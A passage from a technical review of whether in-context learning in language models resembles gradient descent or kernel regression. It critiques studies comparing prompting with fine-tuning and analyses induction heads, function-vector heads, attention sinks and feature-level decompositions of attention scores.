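Without any examples, the head would apply the matrix $W_0$. The examples add $\Delta W$, a sum of outer products of values and keys. The dual form shows that gradient descent on a linear layer also adds a sum of outer products, of error signals and inputs, so the values can be interpreted as gradients that the model computes as it processes the examples. The values need not be error signals for the task, however, so this interpretation depends on how similar prompting and fine-tuning are in practice.

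"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" compares prompting and fine-tuning in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six text classification tasks, with up to 32 examples per task. To bring fine-tuning as close as possible to prompting, the researchers trained only the key and value matrices, used the same examples in the same order, and took one gradient step per example.

| Measure of similarity | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
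|---|---|---|---|
| Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, share that prompting also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Changes in attention outputs (cosine) | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Attention scores within the question (cosine) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of example tokens by attention (Kendall correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random rankings |

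A cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. These scores are above chance, but they are small, since at a cosine of 0.2 only 4% of the squared length of one change lies along the other. The higher percentages in the first row are hard to interpret without a baseline. On SST2, a set of film review sentences, the smaller model got 92.7% of all the answers right when prompted, so it is not surprising that it also got 91.8% of the ones that fine-tuning had corrected.

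Prompting also improved accuracy much more than fine-tuning did. The smaller model's average accuracy over the six tasks was 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in the prompt. If prompting is implicit fine-tuning, it was considerably more effective than the explicit fine-tuning in this comparison.

Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new attention layer. Gradient descent often includes momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward with decreasing weight. They added a corresponding term to attention, $\sum_{i<t} \eta^{t-i} v_i$, which sums past values and gives older ones less weight. In models with 350 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average accuracy on six prompted tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They point out that the term strengthens attention's preference for recent tokens, which earlier work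 had found helpful. The improvement can therefore be explained without interpreting attention as gradient descent.

### The same scores without any learning

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length 1 before computing how much it changed.

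To see why this matters, let $z$ be the attention output without examples. Suppose prompting changes it to $z + r$ and fine-tuning changes it to $z + r'$, where $r$ and $r'$ are random vectors that have nothing to do with each other. In a space of many dimensions, $z$, $r$ and $r'$ are then nearly orthogonal. If $r$ and $r'$ are each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$, both new outputs have length $2\|z\|$, and the scaled changes are

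$$\frac{z + r}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r - z}{2\|z\|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{z + r'}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r' - z}{2\|z\|}.$$

Both now contain $-z$. The vectors $r - z$ and $r' - z$ each have length $2\|z\|$, and their dot product is $\|z\|^2$, so the cosine is

$$\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\|z\| \cdot 2\|z\|} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Two unrelated changes thus score 0.25, which is higher than either GPT model's average. Random changes of the same length as $z$ would score about 0.15, and very long ones would approach 0.5. Without the scaling, $z$ cancels and the score is zero, which is correct for unrelated changes. When Deutch and colleagues dropped the scaling, the average similarity between prompting and fine-tuning fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

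To check whether 0.102 is meaningful, they then ran the same procedure on a model with the same architecture but random weights. An untrained model cannot learn from its prompt, so any similarity it shows must come from something else. The table shows the unscaled cosines for attention outputs on five of the tasks.

| Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
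| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Both rows average 0.09, so the measure evidently reflects something that prompting and fine-tuning share in any network of this design, whether or not the network has learned anything.

Deutch and colleagues' summary that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones is right for attention outputs but too strong for attention weights. For the weights, they replaced the original measure, which compared the attention scores themselves, with one that compares how the scores change. On this measure, the trained model averaged 0.22 over the five tasks and the untrained model 0.15, although the trained model scored higher on only three.

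### What each layer has access to

Prompting and fine-tuning also differ in which layers can influence a change. When a model reads examples in its prompt, the change in the fifth layer's output can depend only on what the first five layers compute. Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality. Fine-tuning does not obey it, because the change to the fifth layer's weights depends on a gradient that starts from the error in the final prediction and passes back through all the later layers. Prompting therefore cannot reproduce ordinary fine-tuning layer by layer.

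They tried a form of gradient descent that respects the constraint. It applies the model's output stage directly to each layer's result to get an early guess at the next token, then uses the error of that guess to train only that layer.

The average similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention. AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic, was an exception on both measures. The gains are modest, and they may arise only because the new method produces larger gradients and so alters the layers more. Untrained models were scored only with ordinary gradient descent, so it is unclear how much of the gain they would share.

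### Possible weights and actual weights

Shen and colleagues studied LLaMA-7B, a larger model with about seven billion parameters. They compared its weights with those that von Oswald's construction requires, to test whether pretrained weights carry out gradient descent and not only whether some weights could.

In that construction, the query and key matrices copy the input half of each token and ignore the answer half. LLaMA's token vectors have 4,096 entries. If inputs and answers each had that many, the matrices would be 8,192 by 8,192 and contain 4,096 ones, so more than 99.99% of their entries would be zero. Shen and colleagues counted the entries of LLaMA's query, key and value matrices that fell below a small threshold and found far fewer than the construction requires.

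That comparison is weaker than it looks because the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate all the token vectors and adjust the matrices to match, the network computes the same thing, but the matrices fill with nonzero numbers. Their outputs would still not depend on half of all directions, and testing for that would be fairer to the construction.

Shen and colleagues also point out that the construction divides by the number of examples, so the weights would have to change with the length of the prompt and would be infinite with no examples. Softmax attention could supply such a factor, since it divides by a sum over all tokens. They also tracked GPT-J, an open model with public training checkpoints, and found that its ability to classify news from a prompt stayed about the same over a period when its weights kept changing. This shows that in-context learning doesn't require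 one particular set of weights, though many different sets of weights could implement the same algorithm.

Their tests of behaviour do not depend on coordinates. They gave LLaMA one to eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data for 200 passes, and compared the model's ten most likely tokens. These tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. However, fine-tuned models with different learning rates or training times mostly had little overlap with each other too. A mismatch with one fine-tuned model therefore does not rule out a match with another, but it is evidence against the idea that prompting resembles fine-tuning in general.

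Fine-tuning also needed far more data than prompting. On SST2, accuracy was 49% after fine-tuning on eight examples and 75% after 512, and prompting with a few examples generally did better than fine-tuning on the same examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model recognises the task from the examples and then uses what it had already learned.

### Does the order of the examples matter?

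Standard gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. But a language model's answers often change with the order of the examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues put eight news articles and their topics into LLaMA's prompt in ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. They concluded that in-context learning is probably not gradient descent, because reordering the examples must affect equivalent algorithms in the same way.

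Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also process examples one at a time, as in the original experiments, and that its result then depends on their order. The table confirms this with a small calculation that uses the examples (1, 2) and (2, 6) to predict the answer for a new input of 3. The slope starts at 0, and each update changes it by 0.1 times the error times the input. The last row uses von Oswald's construction under a causal mask, where the first example cannot attend to the second.

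| Method | Prediction with (1, 2) first | Prediction with (2, 6) first |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, each on both examples together | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| One step on each example in turn | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| Two gradient-step layers with a causal mask | 6.66 | 6.54 |

So the order test refutes only the comparison with gradient descent in which each update uses all the examples. But Shen and colleagues also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, whose results can depend on the order of the examples, and prompting was still significantly more sensitive to order.

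This weakens the reply but does not refute it, because the size of the effect depends on the learning rate. In the second row of the table, doubling the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the difference between the two predictions, from 0.12 to 0.48. A method with larger steps might be as sensitive as LLaMA. The test shows only that prompting is not equivalent to the optimisers and settings that Shen and colleagues ran.

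### Fine-tuning the whole model or a small one inside it

A second reply is that these studies tested the wrong claim. Deutch and colleagues note that "gradient descent" has two meanings in this literature. For Dai and colleagues, it means training the language model itself, which has dozens of layers and a correspondingly complicated gradient. In the work on regression, it means training a small, usually linear model whose coefficients exist only in the network's internal vectors. The gradient of such a model has a simple formula that one attention layer can compute, so layer causality is no obstacle.

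The evidence against implicit fine-tuning of the whole model therefore does little to weaken the smaller claim. The order argument does not weaken it either, because layers that each take a gradient step also depend on order once they have a causal mask, as the last row of the table shows.

Shen and colleagues tried to test the smaller claim by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, in the middle of LLaMA or near its end, where earlier work suggested an implicit model might be. The results again differed from prompting, but they acknowledge that they could not search every subset of weights. The value matrix also consists of stored weights, whereas the implicit linear model in the regression experiments is not stored in the weights.

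These tests do not rule out the smaller claim, but that alone does not support it. Von Oswald and colleagues made the claim only for the simple problems they had studied. The paper's first author stressed this in an online discussion and added that a way to check the claim in pretrained models had not yet been found. Other researchers have shown that a transformer could internally run the training procedure of a smaller transformer, but Deutch and colleagues know of no evidence that real models do this. Testing the smaller claim in a language model would require specifying the implicit model's inputs and the error it reduces, because otherwise almost any behaviour is compatible with the claim.

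### Do surprising examples have more influence?

Another approach starts from the idea that anything that learns from its errors should change more after an example it did not expect. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for this effect in how language models choose between two sentence structures.

English speakers can say "Alice gave Bob a book" or "Alice gave a book to Bob". People who have just encountered one structure are more likely to use it themselves, an effect called structural priming. It is stronger when the structure was unexpected. "Give" usually takes the first structure, so "gave a book to Bob" has more influence on the next sentence than "gave Bob a book". Psycholinguists call this the inverse frequency effect, and many attribute it to error-driven learning.

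Zhou and colleagues built 92,400 pairs of sentences with 22 verbs. They put the first sentence of each pair in the prompt and measured how the model divided its probability between the two versions of the second. They also measured how strongly the model prefers the "to" structure for each verb. If more surprising sentences have more influence, the share of probability on the "to" version should fall as the first verb's preference for "to" rises, because a "to" sentence becomes less surprising and the other structure becomes more surprising. The slope should therefore be negative after either kind of first sentence. The table gives the slopes, with 95% confidence intervals, for sentences whose recipient is a pronoun.

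| Model | After "gave him a book" | After "gave a book to him" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | −0.037 (−0.090 to 0.015) | 0.011 (−0.043 to 0.065) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −0.086 (−0.126 to −0.045) | −0.020 (−0.067 to 0.026) |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.099 (−0.134 to −0.063) | −0.059 (−0.113 to −0.005) |
| GPT-3 | −0.078 (−0.114 to −0.043) | −0.078 (−0.121 to −0.035) |

The effect was absent in all three sizes of GPT-2 and clearest in the two largest models. With nouns in place of pronouns, every interval included zero. As a check, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on single sentences, and the effect appeared, as expected from explicit gradient descent. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) independently reports a verb-dependent inverse frequency effect in modern language models.

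These results are evidence from ordinary pretrained models that surprising examples have a larger effect. They are much weaker evidence for gradient descent, which is only one kind of error-driven learning. A learner that only counts also shows the inverse frequency effect, without computing a gradient. If it has seen a verb with "to" in 2 of 10 sentences, one more such sentence raises its estimate from 0.20 to 0.27. If it has seen the verb with "to" in 8 of 10, the estimate rises only from 0.80 to 0.82. Many Bayesian learners would also show the effect.

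In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) later looked for the error signal inside the model using steering vectors, which summarise the effect of a prompt on a model's internal state. They ran Llama models on prompts that repeated one verb in one structure, recorded the internal vector at the final verb and averaged it over ten prompts. They then added this average to the model's state while it processed a new sentence with no prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter model, vectors from the fifteenth layer onwards reproduced structural priming for every verb.

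The vectors also contained the verb's preference in a form the model uses. When Zhou and colleagues edited a vector to reverse that preference, the relation between preference and priming strength also reversed. The vectors also held information about how surprising each sentence had been, and editing it changed the model's choices step by step. But unedited vectors did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect, so although the vectors contain an error signal, it does not appear to drive the priming they cause. The effect of surprise in ordinary prompts may depend on something a steering vector leaves out, such as attention to the earlier sentence itself.

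### Nearest neighbours or logistic regression?

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared prompting with two simple classifiers rather than with fine-tuning. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar known examples and so resembles a crude kernel smoother, and logistic regression, a linear classifier that gradient descent can train. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six text datasets. For each question, they retrieved up to 30 similar examples and gave them to both the language model and the two classifiers.

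Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two classifiers. It is 1 when they always give the same label and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. With ten examples from AG News, GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.87 with the nearest-neighbour vote and 0.84 with logistic regression. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to agreement. On a dataset where the task is to tell human-written from machine-written text, GPT-4o-mini got 58% right and the nearest-neighbour vote 59%, but their kappa was 0.03, so they were often right about different texts.

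Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that in-context learning is closer to nearest neighbours than to gradient descent, but the evidence for a difference is weak. For GPT-4o-mini with ten examples, the kappas for the two classifiers are 0.49 and 0.48, averaged over the six datasets with 50 questions from each. The classifiers also used different information. The nearest-neighbour classifier returned the most common label in the prompt, because all the retrieved examples voted, while logistic regression used word frequencies. Narnoli and Surdeanu also acknowledge that a nonlinear classifier trained by gradient descent might have matched better than a linear one.

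The language models agreed with the simple classifiers mostly on datasets where the retrieved examples were relevant to the question. With 20 examples, the correlation between human ratings of relevance and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the nearest-neighbour vote was 0.80, across only six datasets. Where the examples were less relevant, the language models often did much better than the classifiers. On SST2 with ten examples, GPT-4o-mini got 92% right and the nearest-neighbour vote got 72%. A method that used only the examples could hardly do this, so any account that treats prompting as regression on the prompt must also include what the model learned in training.

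### Learning functions from numbers

Pretraining exposes language models to sentiment and news topics, but not to an arbitrary numerical function. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on such functions. The models received up to 49 input-output pairs from a random function and had to predict the output at a new input. The functions had one to four input variables and came from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Each process has a kernel that determines how smooth its functions are.

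For such functions the best prediction is known. If $K$ holds the similarities between the known inputs, $k_*$ their similarities to the new input and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, it is

$$\hat{y} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

which is kernel ridge regression. The language models' errors generally approached those of this method as the number of examples grew. They were also well below the expected error of copying the output of the nearest known input. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other.

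Close agreement with the best predictor is more notable here than in the small transformers of the regression experiments, because nobody trained Qwen-3 specifically on these functions, but it still does not show which method the model uses. On some rough functions, the language models had lower error than Gaussian-process regression after a few examples. No method can beat the true optimum on average, so Gaussian-process regression was apparently not a strict lower bound on the error. The upper reference, copying the nearest output, is also lenient. Akata and colleagues give the functions and the noise the same variance, 0.001, so always guessing zero does at least as well.

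They also tried to infer which functions the models are biased toward, by calculating how probable the models' predictions would be under different kernels. The predictions were most probable under a kernel that produces rough functions. However, even predictions from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel were more probable under the rough one, because a rough kernel allows a wider range of answers. After they corrected for this, the bias toward rough kernels disappeared in some cases. A bias toward shorter length scales remained, which means that the models favor functions whose outputs change quickly as the input changes.

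### Examples with scores instead of answers

All these comparisons use examples with correct answers. A language model can also learn from its own earlier attempts when each one comes with a score. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) likens this to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE makes outputs more likely if they scored above average and less likely if they scored below, in proportion to the difference.

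They prove that one layer of linear attention can carry out such an update. Let each token contain an output vector $y_i$ and its score $r_i$. If the queries and keys read only the score, and the values read only the output vector, attention adds $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_i y_i$ to the model's internal vector $h$. REINFORCE would move $h$ along

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla_h \log P(y_i \mid h) = \sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})(y_i - \bar{y}) = \sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\, y_i,$$

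where $\bar{r}$ is the average score and $\bar{y}$ the output vector the model expects. The term with $\bar{y}$ vanishes because the centred scores sum to zero. The two updates are equal if the prompt contains centred scores and the output layer is the identity matrix. Neither holds in the experiments, which used raw scores and ordinary language models, so the proof establishes only that some weights could do this.

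In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote prompts for a reading comprehension test and a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers scored eight attempts at a time, showed them to the model with their scores and measured how the probability of each attempt changed. Higher-scoring attempts gained more, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.03.

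The attempts always appeared in ascending order of score, so a tendency to repeat recent text could also produce the correlation. Shuffling the labels without moving the attempts would not rule this out. An intervention inside the models is better evidence that the scores themselves matter. Erasing the internal vectors at the score tokens had little effect in early layers but sharply reduced the correlation in late ones.

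Kaneko and Baldwin also compared prompting with one actual REINFORCE step on the same eight attempts. The changes in log-probability had a cosine above 0.45 for every model on both tasks. This is much higher than the corrected scores for prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, but it compares changes in eight output probabilities instead of changes inside each layer. If both procedures make most of the attempts more likely, the cosine will be positive even when the attempts they boost most are different.

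## What attention heads in language models average and select

Comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning mostly examine a language model's behavior, but researchers can also record how its attention heads weight each part of a prompt. Every softmax head is algebraically a kernel smoother over its own values. This does not establish whether any head's average explains the model's answer, or what the learned similarity function measures.

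### From Bayesian prediction to kernel regression

In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a model that predicts text well should behave like kernel regression on the examples in its prompt. They assume that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, one for each task. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each. The prompt holds independent examples of a single task, and a delimiter between them, such as a line break, restarts the process. They also assume that the tasks differ enough for the right one to be identified from the examples.

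Multiplying the transition and emission probabilities along a text $x$ gives a matrix that summarises what the text implies about its continuation. Let $t_x$ be the vector of the matrix's entries. Han and colleagues define the kernel

$$K(x, x') = t_x^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, t_{x'},$$

where $\Sigma$ records how the entries vary together in pretraining text. If $\Sigma$ were exactly $\mathbb{E}[t_{x_i} t_{x_i}^\top]$ for the examples in the prompt, then

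$$\mathbb{E}\big[K(x, x_i)\, t_{x_i}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[t_{x_i} t_{x_i}^\top\big]\, \Sigma^{-1}\, t_x = t_x.$$

The weighted average of the examples' vectors therefore recovers the vector of the new input. Han and colleagues treat the probability of each label as a linear function of $t_x$, so the same weighted average of the labels recovers the label probabilities. (Strictly, linearity holds for the joint probability of text and label. A conditional probability also requires dividing by the probability of the text.)

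The theorem bounds the difference between this average and the Bayesian prediction by two terms. One shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. The other depends on how much the task's text differs from pretraining text in general, and more examples do not reduce it.

Exact Bayesian prediction requires a chain of matrix multiplications that grows with the prompt, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot carry out. The average needs only one attention layer if earlier layers have computed something like $t_x$ for each example.

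But the kernel in the theorem is a plain dot product, which can be negative, and the proof divides by the number of examples instead of the total similarity. The prediction therefore has the same form as the preconditioned gradient step that Zhang and colleagues derived for a trained layer of linear attention. Han and colleagues call the correspondence with softmax attention a loose analogy, so the case that language models do kernel smoothing depends on their experiment.

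### Averaging labels in GPT-J

Han and colleagues tested GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 448 attention heads in 28 layers. Each prompt contained labelled sentences from the film-review dataset SST2, followed by an unlabelled one. For each head, they recorded the attention weights at the last token, where the model predicts its answer. They took the largest weight on any token of an example as that example's weight, added up the example weights for each label, and chose the label with the largest total.

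Suppose two positive examples have weights of 0.05 and 0.01, and two negative ones have 0.02 and 0.03. The totals are 0.06 and 0.05, so the reconstructed answer is "positive". The head's weights on the rest of the prompt do not affect this answer.

The best heads were in layers 16 to 21. One head in layer 17 reproduced GPT-J's own answer for 89.2% of the sentences and the correct answer for 86.4%.

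Picking the best of 448 heads inflates the observed match, but luck alone cannot explain it. If every head guessed at random on the 872 sentences of the SST2 validation set, the best would match about 55% of the answers. A stricter baseline accounts for GPT-J being right 89.6% of the time. If the model and the head made unrelated errors, they would still agree on about 79% of the sentences. The observed match is higher, so they also tend to make the same mistakes.

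The effect of selection is larger when one head is used for several tasks. Han and colleagues repeated the test on five more datasets. The average match over all six was about 77% with the best head for each task and 71% with a single head for all of them. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, it fell from 83.6% to 71.4%. They chose the single head for its average score on these same tasks, so the match on a new task might be lower still. The reported numbers also need some caution, because the paper gives GPT-J's accuracy on SST2 as 89.6% in one place and 80.5% in another, and the results for hateful and offensive tweets are identical to three decimals for both ways of choosing a head.

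A match does not show that the head's average produces the answer, either. If earlier layers have already classified the new sentence as positive, that may cause a later head to attend to positive examples. Its average would then match the answer without causing it. Han and colleagues did not remove the heads to see whether the answers changed.

Their analysis of the weights gives more reason to consider this possibility. They gave GPT-J each text on its own and compared its predictions for what comes next. The heads that reconstructed answers well tended to put more weight on examples whose predicted continuations resembled those of the new sentence, although the correlations were not high. Film reviews with similar predicted continuations probably have similar sentiment. The kernel may therefore already separate positive reviews from negative ones using what the model learned in pretraining,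 and the labels in the prompt may only name the two groups.

Kernel regression accounts for some known facts about prompting. Examples similar to the question help more, just as a narrower bandwidth reduces bias, and changing the set of labels changes the possible answers. Han and colleagues list two facts that they say it cannot explain. The first is that the order of the examples affects a language model's answers but not a kernel regression's, though a kernel that depends on position as well as content would be sensitive to order. The second is harder to explain. Sewon Min and colleagues found that models often do nearly as well when the labels in the prompt are random, but an average of random labels carries no information about the right answer.

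Nobody seems to have repeated the label-averaging test on a newer language model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cites the GPT-J result, but it builds a kernel into its own model instead of looking for one in an existing model. In the nearest recent measurement, Kaneko and Baldwin showed models their own earlier attempts with scores. In Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models, attention to an attempt rose with its score, with average rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.43 and 0.49 to 0.71 in the best layer. The attempts were shown in ascending order, which could again account for part of this correlation.

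### Induction heads as smoothers

The kernel description fits induction heads much more closely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by their behavior on a repeated sequence. When a text contains A followed by B and A appears again, the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

As in the circuits that Gonon and colleagues studied, an earlier head first copies information about each token into the position after it. Suppose every token $t$ has an embedding $e(t)$ of length 1, orthogonal to all the others. An idealised induction head then computes

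$$q_i = \beta\, e(t_i), \qquad k_j = e(t_{j-1}), \qquad v_j = e(t_j),$$

so the key describes the preceding token and the value describes the token itself. If $\beta$ already includes the usual scaling, the score is $\beta$ at every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token, and 0 everywhere else. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single match gets 13% of the weight when $\beta = 5$ and 96% when $\beta = 10$.

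As $\beta$ grows, the output approaches the plain average of the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If "Aunt" has appeared three times, followed by "Sally" twice and "Mary" once, the head returns two-thirds of the embedding of "Sally" plus one-third of the embedding of "Mary". This is the Nadaraya-Watson estimate of the next token given the current one, with the text so far as the data set. Most attention heads have no obvious function to estimate, but this one estimates the function from a word to its successor.

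Real induction heads often match more loosely. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that heads in the early layers of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku often copy literally, while many in the middle layers match on something more abstract. One of them attended from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The query encoded a vowel sound at the end of a line, the key encoded a line break after such a sound, and the head copied the line break. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". All of these heads still copy what came next, and differ from literal induction heads only in their kernel.

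### Function-vector heads and in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified other heads that might play this role. Their average output over many prompts for one task represents the task itself. Adding this average, called the function vector, to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

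In GPT-J, these heads attend most to the answers in the examples, as a label-averaging smoother would, but averaging the answers cannot explain what the heads do. If the prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo and then asks about Peru, no weighted average of Paris and Tokyo gives Lima. The values must therefore carry information about the relation between a country and its capital, which later parts of the network apply to Peru. The head is still exactly a kernel smoother, but it averages these values rather than the answers themselves. Averaging the answers can work only when the right one already appears in the prompt, as in sentiment classification.

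In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To measure induction, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and recorded each head's attention weight on the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. To measure the function-vector effect, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

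In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores are still correlated, since a typical function-vector head ranks at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. This correlation probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads without accounting for it, accuracy on prompted tasks fell more than when they disabled random heads. When they left the function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy only slightly more than disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads that were not also induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

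Which heads matter more also depends on how in-context learning is defined. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured it as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the difference was smaller in larger models. Copying helps predict repeated names and phrases in a long text, but a prompt with ten solved examples more often requires a new answer.

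The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt tested both groups on prompted tasks, but they selected function-vector heads for their effect on such tasks and induction heads for their attention to random tokens. They reduced this advantage by using different tasks for selection and testing. Disabling heads in a trained model also doesn't show whether the model needed them during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

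### Attention sinks

A smoother's weights sum to one even when no key is relevant to the query. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on a token that carries little content, usually the first one in the text. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023.

The effect on the average is easy to calculate. Let $K_j$ be the unnormalised weight of token $j$, and suppose that the first token, number 0, has a value vector of zero. The output is then

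$$o = \frac{\sum_{j \ge 1} K_j v_j}{K_0 + \sum_{j \ge 1} K_j},$$

which is the ordinary weighted average of the other tokens, multiplied by the share of attention they receive. If $K_0 = 100$ and the other weights add up to 5, the head outputs only 5% of that average. If a strong match raises their total to 900, it outputs 90%. A statistician could get the same effect by adding an imaginary data point with output zero to a kernel smoother. The sink lets a head contribute almost nothing when it finds no good match, which a textbook smoother cannot do.

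Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured how close real heads come to this in five open models from 2023 and 2024. In every model, the median length of the first token's value vector was between 5% and 30% of the typical length in the same head. The vector also pointed slightly away from the other tokens' values, with a median cosine of about −0.1 to −0.2, so attending to the first token subtracts a little of what those values have in common.

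They also classified heads by the token that contributes most, meaning the one with the largest product of attention weight and the length of its value vector. The table gives the share of heads in which each kind of token most often contributed most on a collection of web text.

| Model | Current token | First token | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 6.5% | 19.9% | 73.5% |
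| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 11.1% | 60.0% | 28.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 6.0% | 41.1% | 52.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 14.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 17.2% | 50.7% | 32.1% |

The shares changed by less than five percentage points on Wikipedia text, but they differ greatly between models. The first token contributes the most in 20% to 60% of heads, even though its value vector is short.

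Sinks complicate the evidence for selection. The max-margin theorems predict that training concentrates attention on the tokens most useful for the prediction, but a head that puts 95% of its weight on the first token looks equally selective even though it has selected almost nothing. Mudarisov and colleagues therefore examined each token's contribution, which is its value multiplied by its attention weight. The contributions of the most-attended tokens lay closer to their own sum than those of randomly chosen tokens. But many tokens with less attention made similar contributions, so the most-attended tokens did not form a separate cluster. Including the sink among the selected tokens roughly halved the measure of separation, and in Llama 3.2 it fell from about 0.6 to 0.15 for the top 16 tokens.

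These statistics also don't reliably identify important heads. Removing one head in the first layer of the larger Gemma model raised the prediction loss by 79.8, while removing any other single head raised it by at most 1.7. Mudarisov and colleagues used their head types to decide which heads to remove, but simpler rules often did as well or better.

### What the learned similarity measures

Regression problems have natural candidates for the kernel. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* reports that small transformers trained on smooth functions learn query-key scores that correlate highly with a Gaussian kernel. Text has no such candidate, so researchers try to break the scores into interpretable parts.

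The usual method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and label them by looking at the texts that activate them. If the query token's vector is $\sum_i a_i f_i$ and the key token's is $\sum_j b_j f_j$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

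$$q \cdot k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, G_{ij}, \qquad G_{ij} = f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, f_j.$$

In practice, extra terms account for constants and for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that the table of numbers $G_{ij}$ depends only on the weights, while the activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ change with the text. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied this kind of split to a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

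Each pair of query and key features adds a term to the scaled score. The kernel is the exponential of that score, so each pair multiplies the token's unnormalised weight by its own factor. A pair that adds 3 to the score multiplies the weight by about 20, and one that subtracts 3 divides it by the same factor. The learned kernel is therefore a product of many small kernels, each of which compares one feature of the query with one feature of the key.

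*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", and the model completes the name with "Sue". Two pairs of features contributed separately to the attention on "Sue". One pair matched "Mary" with "token after Mary", as in the idealised induction head. The other matched a feature for names of aunts and uncles with itself.

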